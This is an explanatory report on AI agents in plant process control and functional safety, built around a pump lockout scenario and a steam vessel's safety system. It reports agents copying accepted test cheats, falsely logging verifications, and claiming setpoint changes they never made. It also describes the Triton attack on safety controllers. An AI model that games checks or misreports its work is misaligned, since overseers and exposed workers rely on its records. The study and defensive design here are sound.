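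Suppose plant agents share a log, and one of them writes "P-101 isolation verified" after reading only the PLC's running signal. If the software accepts the entry because the field is filled in, later agents may treat reading that signal as the approved way to verify isolation. Agents can already report checks they never made, and a shared log could lead other agents to do the same. It would be prudent to hide earlier agents' conclusions from a checking agent until it has recorded its own.

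Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. At a plant, a technician could inspect a sample of isolations unannounced and compare the findings with the agents' records.

Warnings from honest agents worked best early. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In another experiment, where the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In a Google DeepMind study quoted by Import AI (2026), an exploit spread through a library shared by 100 agents, and some agents objected. They had a private channel for grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. An agent's doubts about P-101 therefore have to go to someone on shift.

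The rates will not apply directly to pumps. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Memory also affected how often agents cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each check is therefore an easy precaution.

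### Honeywell's case for agents that verify their own results

In BizTech Magazine's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford, who runs Honeywell's projects and automation business, describes agents that carry out approved workflows and "verify results" while operators supervise and handle exceptions. He says fixed rules, such as equipment constraints and safe operating windows, must limit every action, and he would keep people involved in safety-critical decisions, emergencies and unfamiliar situations. TeckNexus' *Where Industrial AI Agents Should Be Allowed to Act Alone* paraphrases "verify results" as agents verifying "their own outcomes", which is a little stronger than Ford's wording.

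In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions, along with a proof of concept at Borouge International's complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates.

Ford's position is sensible for running a process. An agent that starts P-101 and confirms that the flow has risen will catch many failures, and sooner than a busy operator would. But this is not independent verification, because the agent is judging its own work and the Department of Energy's definition requires a separate person to check it.

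Ordinary software can enforce the fixed limits whatever the agent concludes, but these limits, like those on setpoints, do not stop P-101 from starting while somebody is working on it.

Honeywell could fairly answer that people also verify their own work, as the fitter does under OSHA's lockout rule. But the fitter tries to start the pump or has an electrician measure at the terminals, which provides evidence independent of opening the switch. The fitter also has a strong personal reason to be careful. An agent would need a separately wired sensor to get comparable evidence, and it could still have misidentified the pump.

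Ford suggests logbook updates and shift handovers among the early uses, and gives a low-risk log entry as an example of what a site might automate. In maintenance, a log entry can carry more risk than it seems to. If the agent writes "P-101 seal job complete" because the permit's planned end time has passed, the next shift may plan around it, and every later check then relies on the agent's unchecked conclusion. Entries should record what the agent knows, for example "permit end time passed at 2:00 p.m., no hand-back received".

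The rule for human approval depends in the same way on what the agent knows. In Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* (2026), a director in Honeywell's life-sciences business describes a design in which critical decisions need approval from a qualified person. Starting a pump while a fitter is working at the shaft is a critical decision, but an agent with no record of the job would treat it as a routine start that needs no approval.

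### Adding an AI check without removing a human one

Correlated errors are a much weaker objection to an AI checker that is added to the existing checks than to one that replaces a person. Suppose two people check each isolation and share a tenth of their misses, so that about 1 error in 925 gets past both. Adding an agent that catches only half of those errors would cut the rate to about 1 in 1,850. If the site replaces the second person with an equally accurate agent that works from the first person's equipment list, and the shared fraction of misses, *b*, rises to 0.6, the rate becomes 1 in 166, more than five times the original.

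An agent can also help keep human checks independent. If each person scans a code at every valve, software could flag two signatures made 20 seconds apart, or a verifier who apparently covered 15 devices across the site in a minute. Zhao and colleagues report that auditing with barcodes improved nurses' adherence to double checks, although the evidence was limited.

The verifier should record the label and position of each device before seeing the agent's result. A verifier who sees "AI check passed" before walking to the pump is primed to expect a pass.

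False alarms could make this check less effective. Suppose 10 isolations in 1,000 are wrong, and the agent catches half of them but also objects to 5% of the correct ones. Staff would get about 50 false alarms and 5 real ones, and many would soon stop checking them. If the agent names one valve and explains its doubt, staff can resolve the objection in a few minutes, so they are more likely to act on it than on a general warning.

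The longer-term risk is that someone cuts the second visit to save time after the agent has agreed with the verifiers for a year. But they would also agree if they were missing the same errors. Before removing the human check, managers would need to know how many errors it catches that the agent misses, which they can measure only while people are still doing the check.

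## Safety functions and the standards for AI in them

Checking a command before it runs can keep P-101 from starting. If a dangerous command gets through, plants with serious process hazards rely on a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate control system whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process passes a limit. The standards for these systems set out in detail how independent a protection must be. They also let engineers calculate how much protection a plant loses when one agent is involved in two protections.

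### How a safety instrumented system works

Suppose the plant also has a closed vessel heated by steam, and an agent adjusts the steam through the ordinary PLC. If the agent lets in too much, the pressure rises and the vessel could burst.

The SIS on this vessel has its own pressure transmitter, controller and steam shut-off valve. When the pressure reaches a fixed limit, the controller cuts the current that holds the valve open, and a spring closes it. A power cut or a broken wire also closes the valve.

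The valve may go years without having to close. If it sticks in the open position, nobody will know until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers therefore grade each safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. For a single device with a constant rate λ of hidden dangerous failures and a test every *T* years:

average PFD ≈ λ*T*/2

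A valve that sticks once in 100 years on average and is tested every year has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.005. If it is tested only every four years, the PFD rises to 0.02.

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | PFD | Failures when needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Up to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Up to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

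These ranges apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. They come from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics in any industry and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries. Neither is law in itself, but British and American safety regulators treat IEC 61511 or its American version as good practice.

IEC 61511 requires enough separation that the ordinary control system cannot compromise the SIS, because the ordinary system often causes the emergency. If both used one pressure transmitter and it stuck at a low reading, the PLC would keep adding steam and the SIS would not trip. The two regulators at Winthrop Avenue failed together for much the same reason.

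A separate SIS can still communicate with other systems, and most plants send its data to the supervisory system so that operators can see it. But under IEC 61511, any hardware or software that could stop a safety function from working counts as part of the SIS and must meet the same requirements. The standard does not mention agents. If the rule applies to them, an agent that can write to the safety controller would be part of the SIS, and the site would have to show that it meets the required SIL.

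The standard also limits how much a site may rely on its ordinary control system. Unless the site builds that system to the safety standard, it may not claim a PFD below 0.1 for a protection in the system, or assume that the system causes a dangerous failure less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

None of this protects the fitter at P-101, because the SIS responds to pressure and the pump can start without pushing any pressure past its limit. Even if OSHA eventually accepts some control circuits in place of a padlock, the vessel's SIS would not be one of them.

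### Bypasses and assessors

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a safety function to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. IEC 61511 allows this only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough during the bypass. Somebody must authorise it, operators must be able to see that it is on, and the site must set a time limit and keep a log.

The time limit matters because the PFD is 1 during a bypass. A function with a PFD of 0.005 is unavailable for an average of 44 hours a year. Another 44 hours in bypass raises that year's average PFD to about 0.01, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. The yearly average understates the risk during the bypass, when a dangerous steam command is 200 times as likely to get past the safety function as at any other time.

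The usual substitute during a bypass is an operator who watches a gauge and closes a valve by hand. Giving that job to an agent that also controls the steam would replace an independent protection with the system most likely to cause the problem, even if the agent watched the gauge more consistently than a person. It would be safer to take the steam valve out of the agent's control until the bypass is off.

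Somebody also has to judge whether the whole safety system is good enough. IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for that assessor:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A person who did not do the work |
| 2 | An independent person or a separate department |
| 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

Complexity, a novel design or a lack of experience with similar systems is a reason to choose the stricter option where the table gives two. At most plants, all three would apply to a language-model agent. For process plants, IEC 61511 also requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. An AI tool could help that person review thousands of pages of design documents, but on a plain reading of the standard it cannot fill the role.

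### A risk calculation for the steam-heated vessel

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent sends one dangerous steam command a year. Three protections then stand between the command and a burst vessel. An operator responds to a high-pressure alarm (PFD 0.1), the safety function closes the steam valve (PFD 0.005), and a mechanical relief valve vents the vessel (PFD 0.01). If they fail independently, the accident rate is:

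1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year

That is 5 in a million a year, within the site's target of 10 in a million.

Now suppose the site lets the same agent handle the alarm. The error that led the agent to send the command, such as a wrong reading or a mistaken idea about the process, may also lead it to dismiss the alarm. The alarm response is no longer independent of the cause, so it earns no credit and its PFD becomes 1. The rate rises to 50 in a million, five times the target, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

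| Arrangement | Accidents per million years |
| --- | --- |
| An operator handles the alarm | 5 |
| The agent handles the alarm | 50 |
| The agent handles the alarm, and the site improves the safety function to a PFD of 0.001 | 10 |
| The agent handles the alarm, and the same error leads it to disable the safety function | 10,000 |

Many sites will choose something in between, in which the agent filters the alarms and an operator responds to the ones it passes on. To meet the target, the alarm response can have a PFD of at most 0.2. If the agent hides a fraction *x* of the alarms that its own errors cause, the PFD is *x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), so the agent can hide at most one in nine of those alarms. At that limit, the hidden alarms already account for more than half of the PFD, much as a shared cause of error does with two checkers.

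The result depends just as heavily on the assumed rate of one dangerous command a year. If the agent sent one only every 11 years, the lowest rate IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system, the accident rate would be about 4 in a million even with no credit for the alarm. The agent could then handle its own alarms and still meet the target.

It would be hard to show that an agent is that good. A site needs about three years without a dangerous command to establish with 95% confidence that the agent sends fewer than one a year, and about 34 years to establish that it sends fewer than one every 11 years. A simulator can cover that much operating time quickly, and Yokogawa used one for the Fadhili agents, but a simulated plant contains only the faults that its designers thought to include.

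### The Triton attack

The last row of the table assumes that the agent can write to the SIS. In 2017, attackers gained such access at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malicious software that the security firm FireEye named Triton.

The plant's safety controllers were Triconex units from Schneider Electric. Each ran the same program on three processors and compared the results. The attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. They could send new code from there because somebody had left the controllers' physical key switch in the "program" position.

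The attackers added code that gave them lasting control over the controllers' memory. With it, they could have stopped the SIS from tripping, or made it trip when nothing was wrong. In August 2017 a comparison between the processors failed, and the controllers shut down part of the plant. Engineers investigated and found the malware, which they had not found after a shutdown two months earlier. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the US Department of Justice published charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute.

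The comparison caught an error in the attack but, like the two-channel check, would have missed an error-free change sent to every processor. The key switch could have blocked the first installation, but a US government analysis found that the malware, once installed, worked in any key position.

An agent that ran on the safety engineers' workstation, perhaps to help write test procedures, would already have the access that the attackers had to work to get. A site can avoid this by keeping agents off that workstation, leaving the key switch in the "run" position with the key stored elsewhere, and letting data flow only out of the SIS. The agent can still use that data, for example to stop raising the steam flow when a safety function is in bypass.

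### Advice from CISA and its partners

CISA and partner agencies in six other countries gave the most direct statement about language models and safety in their December 2025 guidance. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false data. Following the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

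Models have become more reliable since then, so this reason may weaken. An agent's failure rate would still be hard to measure, and the agent would still share inputs with the ordinary control system.

The agencies do not define "safety decision." Tripping the vessel's steam valve is clearly one, but it is unclear from the guidance whether starting P-101 during maintenance also counts.

For routine control, the agencies separately advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. In its press release, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarised this advice as involving a person in "critical decisions". That wording is narrower, because it would cover a pump start only if somebody had classed it as critical.

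Several of the practical recommendations bear on problems that already arise with P-101:

- Sites should log the AI under an identity distinct from any user's. An investigator could then tell an agent's start command from an engineer's.
- Operators should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.
- AI-enabled processes should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.
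- Sites should add the ways an AI system can fail to their existing functional safety procedures.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no lasting access to that network. An agent connected this way could advise on the tank level but could not start P-101. The guidance includes cautions for plants that want an agent to control equipment, but it sets no target failure rate and no test that the agent must pass. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

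### What the international standards say about AI

IEC 61508 covers AI only briefly. Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults within the safety system, and it predates language models.

The newer *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The steam-heated vessel is an example of the last case, since an agent runs the process and a conventional SIS limits the damage. The document also has a category for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.

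TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for a plant to comply with.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is supposed to provide requirements, guidance and examples. The committee registered the project for the requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, in May 2024. The proposed scope of the guidance, in *Artificial intelligence*, again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The examples, in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were still a committee draft when voting closed on April 11, 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published by early December 2026.

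Even a finished specification would mostly help people who build safety functions. A designer could use it to decide whether a safety function may rely on a neural network to recognise a person near a robot. It would be less useful to a plant manager whose conventional SIS already meets IEC 61511 and who wants to know how often a new agent will trigger it.

### European Union law

Two EU laws could apply to an AI agent at a plant. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, and the AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk.

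The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. IBF Solutions notes that a correction changed the date from January 14. This law applies mainly to manufacturers. Software sold separately that performs a safety function counts as a safety component. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover planned software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour as it operates with varying levels of autonomy.

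According to the European Parliament, six categories of machinery need an assessment by an outside body. They include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning while it operates, but it is less clear whether it covers a model whose training finished before installation.

The provision most relevant to a plant operator requires anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine to carry out a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it creates a hazard or increases a risthat needs significant new protective measures. The recitals do not mention agents, but a plant that connects one to P-101 has made a digital change, and the agent can start the pump for reasons the pump's manufacturer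 never considered. The plant can argue that no new measures are necessary if the existing padlock and permit deal with that risk, but it has arguably made a substantial modification if it has to add a hardware block to make the agent safe.

The regulation also keeps a much older requirement that machinery have isolators, which must be lockable where reconnection could endanger people. This requirement applies whether or not an AI agent acts on the machinery.

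The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". AI that only optimises performance or automates non-safety tasks does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

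The second half of the definition could cover an agent that has no safety role. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, an agent that controls steam to a vessel that could burst is also a safety component. The guidelines are advice, and they could change because the Commission published them as a draft in May, before the amendment became law.

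Being a safety component is not enough to make the agent high-risk. The product it belongs to must also require an assessment by an outside body, which leads to an odd result at this plant:

- P-101 is an ordinary pump and would not normally need an outside assessment, so the agent that starts it is probably not high-risk under this part of the law, even though a start could injure the fitter.
- Many pressure vessels do need one. An agent that a vendor sells to control steam to such a vessel could be high-risk, and the draft guidelines include add-ons and remote services.

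The vendor of the vessel's agent could argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody because the safety instrumented system (SIS) would close the steam valve. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of harm, but they do not explain how much credit to give a separate protection. With full credit, the vendor avoids the AI rules by relying on the same safety function that its agent will trigger more often.

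A second route to high-risk status covers critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas and electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this route as narrow. The operator must be an officially designated critical entity, and the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. A pressure sensor that uses AI in a water system is covered, but a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not if the existing safety systems still work independently. An agent that starts pumps to save electricity at a water utility would probably not be covered either, although it could do more harm than the sensor.

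| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment |
| By August 2, 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

High-risk systems on the market before these AI Act dates are mostly exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. The law does not make clear whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as such a change. A plant that installs an agent in 2026 and updates its model every few months could face this question several times a year.

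**Machinery and the dispute over a gap.** The last row of the table is there because the 2026 amendment took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that this should spare manufacturers two separate assessments of one machine.

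In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record of why. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not require.

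The gap in time is smaller than they suggest, because the AI Act's duties for other regulated products also start in August 2028 and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027. Their concern about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows what the Commission will write. The supporting standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, counts one published harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, after two missed deadlines.

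### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear law comes closer than the other rules to controlling an actor outside the safety system. Long-standing US regulations allow only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, defined as the equipment that directly affects its power. Other equipment that may affect its power can be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

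These rules predate AI agents. They would bar an agent from manipulating the controls on its own authority, and would let it use a feedwater pump that affects power only if an operator knew and agreed. The rules cover equipment based on what it can do to the reactor, whether or not it is part of a safety system.

US nuclear law also incorporates IEEE 603, an engineering standard that requires that failures in other systems not prevent the safety systems from doing their job. A 2025 executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months, so operators need to check the current wording of all these provisions.

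The regulators' guidance on AI itself is not binding. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They recommend matching scrutiny to how much the AI can do on its own and what would happen if it failed. They expect developers to apply established nuclear engineering practice while there are no AI-specific standards.

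Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a useful precedent in its principles for software in safety systems. It expects the supplier to provide evidence of good development and a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software separately. A chemical plant could ask for the same two kinds of evidence about an agent, although testing every input is already hard for ordinary software and infeasible for a language model.

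### Agents outside the safety function

Most of these documents focus on AI that performs a safety function. Most of the agents that plants are now connecting do not perform one, but they can still create demands on safety functions.

| Document | Status | What it offers on an agent outside the safety function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61511 | Standard | Limits the credit for ordinary controls, but has no method for estimating an agent's error rate |
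| December 2025 guidance by CISA and partners | Advice | Tells sites to add AI failures to their safety procedures |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, advice only | Recognises the case without setting requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Standard in draft | Nothing that a plant can apply yet |
| European Union Machinery Regulation | Law from January 2027 | May require a new assessment when an agent changes a machine's risks |
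| European Union AI Act, as amended | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Covers some agents whose failure endangers people, depending on the product or operator |
| US nuclear regulations | Law | Require a licensed operator's consent for actions that affect reactor power |

An agent can also create more demands without making a mistake or sending a command that anyone would call dangerous. Suppose the vessel's pressure varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 bar, and the SIS trips at 5 bar above the target. If the agent raises the target by 1 bar to increase output, the trip point is 4 standard deviations away. For a normal distribution, the pressure is then about 110 times as likely to be above the trip point at any moment. Real pressures do not follow a normal distribution that closely, but raising the target would still make demands more likely.

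One agent may also control several vessels. Hazard studies usually consider one initial fault at a time, because two unrelated faults rarely happen together. Designers might size a flare line shared by six vessels for two venting at once, which is reasonable when each vessel has its own controller. But an agent that makes the same mistake about steam on all six could cause them to vent together. The relief valves would open as designed, but the line might not carry the flow, so the PFD of 0.01 in the calculation would no longer hold.

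The closest existing US requirement for chemical plants is OSHA's process safety management rule, which covers sites with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to review changes to a covered process's technology, equipment or procedures before making them, except for like-for-like replacements. Connecting an agent to the steam valve would almost certainly count as a change in technology.

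Updates to the agent are harder to classify. A new pressure transmitter of the same model is a like-for-like replacement because its specification describes everything that matters. Two versions of a language model can have the same name, tools and permissions and still respond differently to the same falling level. Engineers reviewing an update can record the new version number, but they can't list what the agent will do differently. A cautious site would review each new version as a change, and would not count the old version's years without a dangerous command as evidence about the new one.

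## Checking an agent's commands against permits and locks

A site can put a separate program between the agent and the PLC to compare every command with the permits and isolations in force at that moment. Reviewing each new version of the agent is not enough, because the site cannot learn from such a review whether a fitter is at P-101 this afternoon. The agent must have no way to edit or bypass the command check, so the check needs its own server, and the PLC should reject any write that comes directly from the agent.

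*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check for power-grid agents. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose an action, which reaches the control interface if the check approves it. Rafy proves that the check never releases a command outside its rules, but the proof assumes that every request passes through the check. An agent that reached the PLC through an engineer's logged-in laptop would break that assumption, however good the rules were.

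### From request to release

A full check has seven steps. Some are already in use on real equipment, and others are only proposals.

| Step | For "start P-101" | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the equipment | Match the name in the request to a PLC address and to the label on the pump | Lists of permitted addresses are in use; matching them to labels in the field is a proposal |
| Class the command | Treat it as a start | Published designs |
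| Look for permits and isolations | Search for every uncancelled permit on P-101 and anything connected to it | Proposal for agents |
| Confirm on site | A named operator at the pump confirms that nobody is exposed | Proposal for agents |
| Release for a limited time | Let the start command stand for 60 seconds | Published design for engineering software |
| Confirm the result | Read a flow meter wired to a different controller | Reading a value back from the same PLC is in use; a separate sensor is a proposal |
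| Log it | Record the request, decision, reason and result | In use |

The best working example is an air-handling plant in South Korea, where Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change one setpoint per run. The changes went through a single piece of software, which checked that the run allowed that setpoint, that the value was in range, that no person had written to the plant recently, and that the changes were not too large or too frequent. The software then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

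The software refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen named a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, and nine exceeded the limit on total change. The agents had to discover the limits from the refusals, so this is not an error rate. In 11 cases the agent tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's notes, should be adjusted together with the one it was allowed to change. Good knowledge of a plant therefore gives an agent more controls to try. An agent that is refused permission to start P-102 may well try P-101 next.

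The checks Joo and Kim describe do not include permits or isolations, and there appears to be no published design that looks them up before releasing an agent's command. The closest existing product is the electronic tag that electric utilities use to block commands to a breaker. A permit lookup would similarly block commands to every machine on an isolation list, from the first isolation until somebody cancels the permit.

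How much checking a command needs depends on its class:

| Class | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Get the tank level | Release |
| Adjust within limits | Raise the target level from 60% to 70% | Release if no machine can start as a result; otherwise treat as a start |
| Start or energise | Start P-101 | Look up permits, and confirm on site where people could be exposed |
| Change logic | Edit the PLC's conditions for a start | Refuse, and leave the change to an engineer |
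| Bypass a protection | Override the trip that stops the pump from running dry | Refuse |

To classify an adjustment correctly, the check needs a list of the machines the PLC can start in response to each setpoint. Stop commands need their own rules because stopping some equipment is dangerous.

On-site confirmation takes the most time of any step. If P-101 starts 20 times a day and each visit takes five minutes, one pump uses 100 minutes of an operator's day. Most sites would limit visits to starts where there is reason for doubt, such as the first start after a permit or any start after a failed one. This saves a lot of time, but if someone is working on the pump and nobody has recorded the job, the start will look routine and no one will visit.

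Approval on a screen is cheaper but much weaker. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for a detector at the physics laboratory CERN, would have an operator approve each command in a control panel after seeing the exact operations it involves. This would show that somebody had read the command, but not that anybody had looked at the machine. A button beside P-101 would provide better evidence, because the operator has to be there to press it. It would be wired into P-101's starter circuit so that the motor can start only within 60 seconds of a press.

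The time limit prevents a start request from waiting in a queue while somebody isolates the pump. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes temporary "leases" of authority for agents that use engineering software. In one test, a job whose authority had expired needed fresh approval even though its computation had finished. The framework does not cover physical safety certification. On P-101, the check would also have to clear the start bit in the PLC when the time ran out.

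Wang and colleagues also distinguish a tool's report of success from evidence that the change happened. A design program can save a file successfully without altering the dimension the agent meant to change. A value read back from the PLC can likewise fail to show that the intended change happened.

The agent's own account cannot replace this step. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. The check should therefore write the log itself. Rafy's version calculates each record's digital fingerprint partly from the previous one, so a record edited later no longer matches the fingerprints that follow. This protects the log from tampering but does not correct inaccurate entries.

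A failure at any step should block the command, even if every other step passes. *ADMITBench* (2026), an offline test of industrial AI advice, uses a similar scoring rule: a good result on one requirement cannot offset a hard failure on another. An open permit on P-101 should therefore block the command even if the agent is confident that the pump is free.

The check must also account for other people and programs using the same machine. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that isolating an agent's software does not stop two legitimate clients from commanding one instrument at the same time. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), software has to claim an instrument before using it. An open permit can serve as the fitter's claim on P-101, and it would protect the fitter better if operators'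 start commands went through the same check.

Even a complete check of an agent's commands would not count as lockout. At Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, operators lock off certain power supplies before people enter an enclosure. According to the laboratory's operator handbook, *Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), these locks do not satisfy lockout requirements, because the people exposed to the hazard did not apply them. A command check's hold on a command is weaker still, because it opens no circuit.

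### Four attempts to start P-101

The fitter is replacing the seal, the level reading is falling, and the agent needs to start a pump. Whether the check blocks the command depends on the records. If a number in them is wrong, the error can be in the check's own table or on the permit.

| State of the records | Result of the check | What keeps the pump still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Blocks the start | The check, with the lock behind it |
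| Permit missing from the register | Releases the start | The lock |
| Wrong number in the address table | Clears P-102, but the command goes to P-101 | The lock |
| Wrong number on the permit, so staff lock P-102 | Releases the start of P-101 | Nothing, unless a test exposed the mistake before work began |
| Register offline | Blocks the start, if designed to do so | The check, with the lock behind it |

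If the records are correct, the check finds the permit, refuses the command, and gives the reason to the agent and the control room. The agent can then ask for P-102, which needs its own lookup. The fitter still needs the lock because a PLC in automatic mode may start P-101 when the level falls. That command comes from inside the PLC, so it doesn't go through the check.

If the fitter has a paper permit that nobody entered in the register, the check treats the request as a routine start and writes the start bit. The disconnect is open and locked, so the motor stays still and the flow meter reads zero. After 60 seconds the check should clear the start bit, record a failed start and block P-101 until somebody has visited it. The agent should not simply try again, because an unexplained failure to start may mean somebody has isolated the pump.

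Rafy's simulation gives some idea of how much a check depends on accurate records. It varied the accuracy of the check's information while keeping the check's logic the same. When the check's model matched the simulated grid, it released none of the 421 unsafe commands proposed in 500 attacked trials. It accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands when the measured loads had errors of up to 20%, and 30.09% when the real limits of the power lines were 20% lower than those on record. These percentages do not carry over to permits, because the grid was small and the commands came from a random generator, not a language model.

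A command can pass the permit check and still reach the wrong pump if the table that links names to PLC addresses is wrong. Suppose the table swaps P-101 and P-102. The agent asks to start P-102, the check finds no permit on P-102, and the command goes to P-101. Sending an operator to look would not help, because the operator would go to P-102, see nobody there and confirm that it is clear. The flow reading would reveal the error within a minute, but that is too late for a fitter working on P-101 without a lock. A button wired into each pump's starter would help, because pressing the one at P-102 would not enable P-101. The site can find such swaps by starting each pump with everyone clear and watching which one turns.

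The other version is more dangerous. A planner writes P-102 on the permit, so staff isolate and lock P-102, but the fitter goes to the leaking pump, P-101. There is no permit for P-101 for the check to find, and the lock is on P-102's switch. Only an attempted start or a voltage test at P-101 can expose the mistake. If the fitter skips the test or presses the start button for P-102, nothing protects them from P-101 starting while they work on it.

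When the permit register is offline, the check cannot tell an absence of permits from a failed connection, so it should refuse the start. If a site issues 40 permits over a ten-hour day, a saved copy of the register that is 30 minutes old lacks two of them on average. The check can therefore safely use an old copy to refuse a start, but not to allow one. After a refusal, an operator can phone the permit office and walk to the pump, but the tank keeps draining in the meantime.

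### When a refusal is dangerous

Refusing to start a cooling pump can be much more serious than leaving a tank low, which is usually an inconvenience. If a reaction gives off heat and its cooling pump fails, the temperature rises until something restores the cooling or stops the reaction. Blocking the standby pump because the permit register is offline would protect any fitter working on it, but there may be no fitter, and everyone near the reactor would be at risk.

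Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested interventions by AI agents in a simulated chemical plant with five pairs of duty and standby pumps. They ran 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults. With no agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. With an agent whose actions went through a validation step, three of the four language models tested reduced the number of stops to between five and eight. The agents could not bypass the plant's 11 safety functions.

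The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no validation, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 when a language model judged its proposals. The last result shows that adding a check can make things worse, either by blocking useful actions or letting harmful ones through.

These results concern lost production more than injuries, because a plant stop usually means that the safety functions worked, and the simulation included no maintenance workers. In four cases where the condenser lost cooling, no agent could have kept the plant running with any of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated.

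### Restarting an unattended site

If a brief loss of power stops the pumps at an unstaffed station 90 minutes from the nearest technician, an agent could restart them within a minute. The station is probably empty, but people are much more likely to be on site after a trip than at a random moment, because their work sometimes causes the trip.

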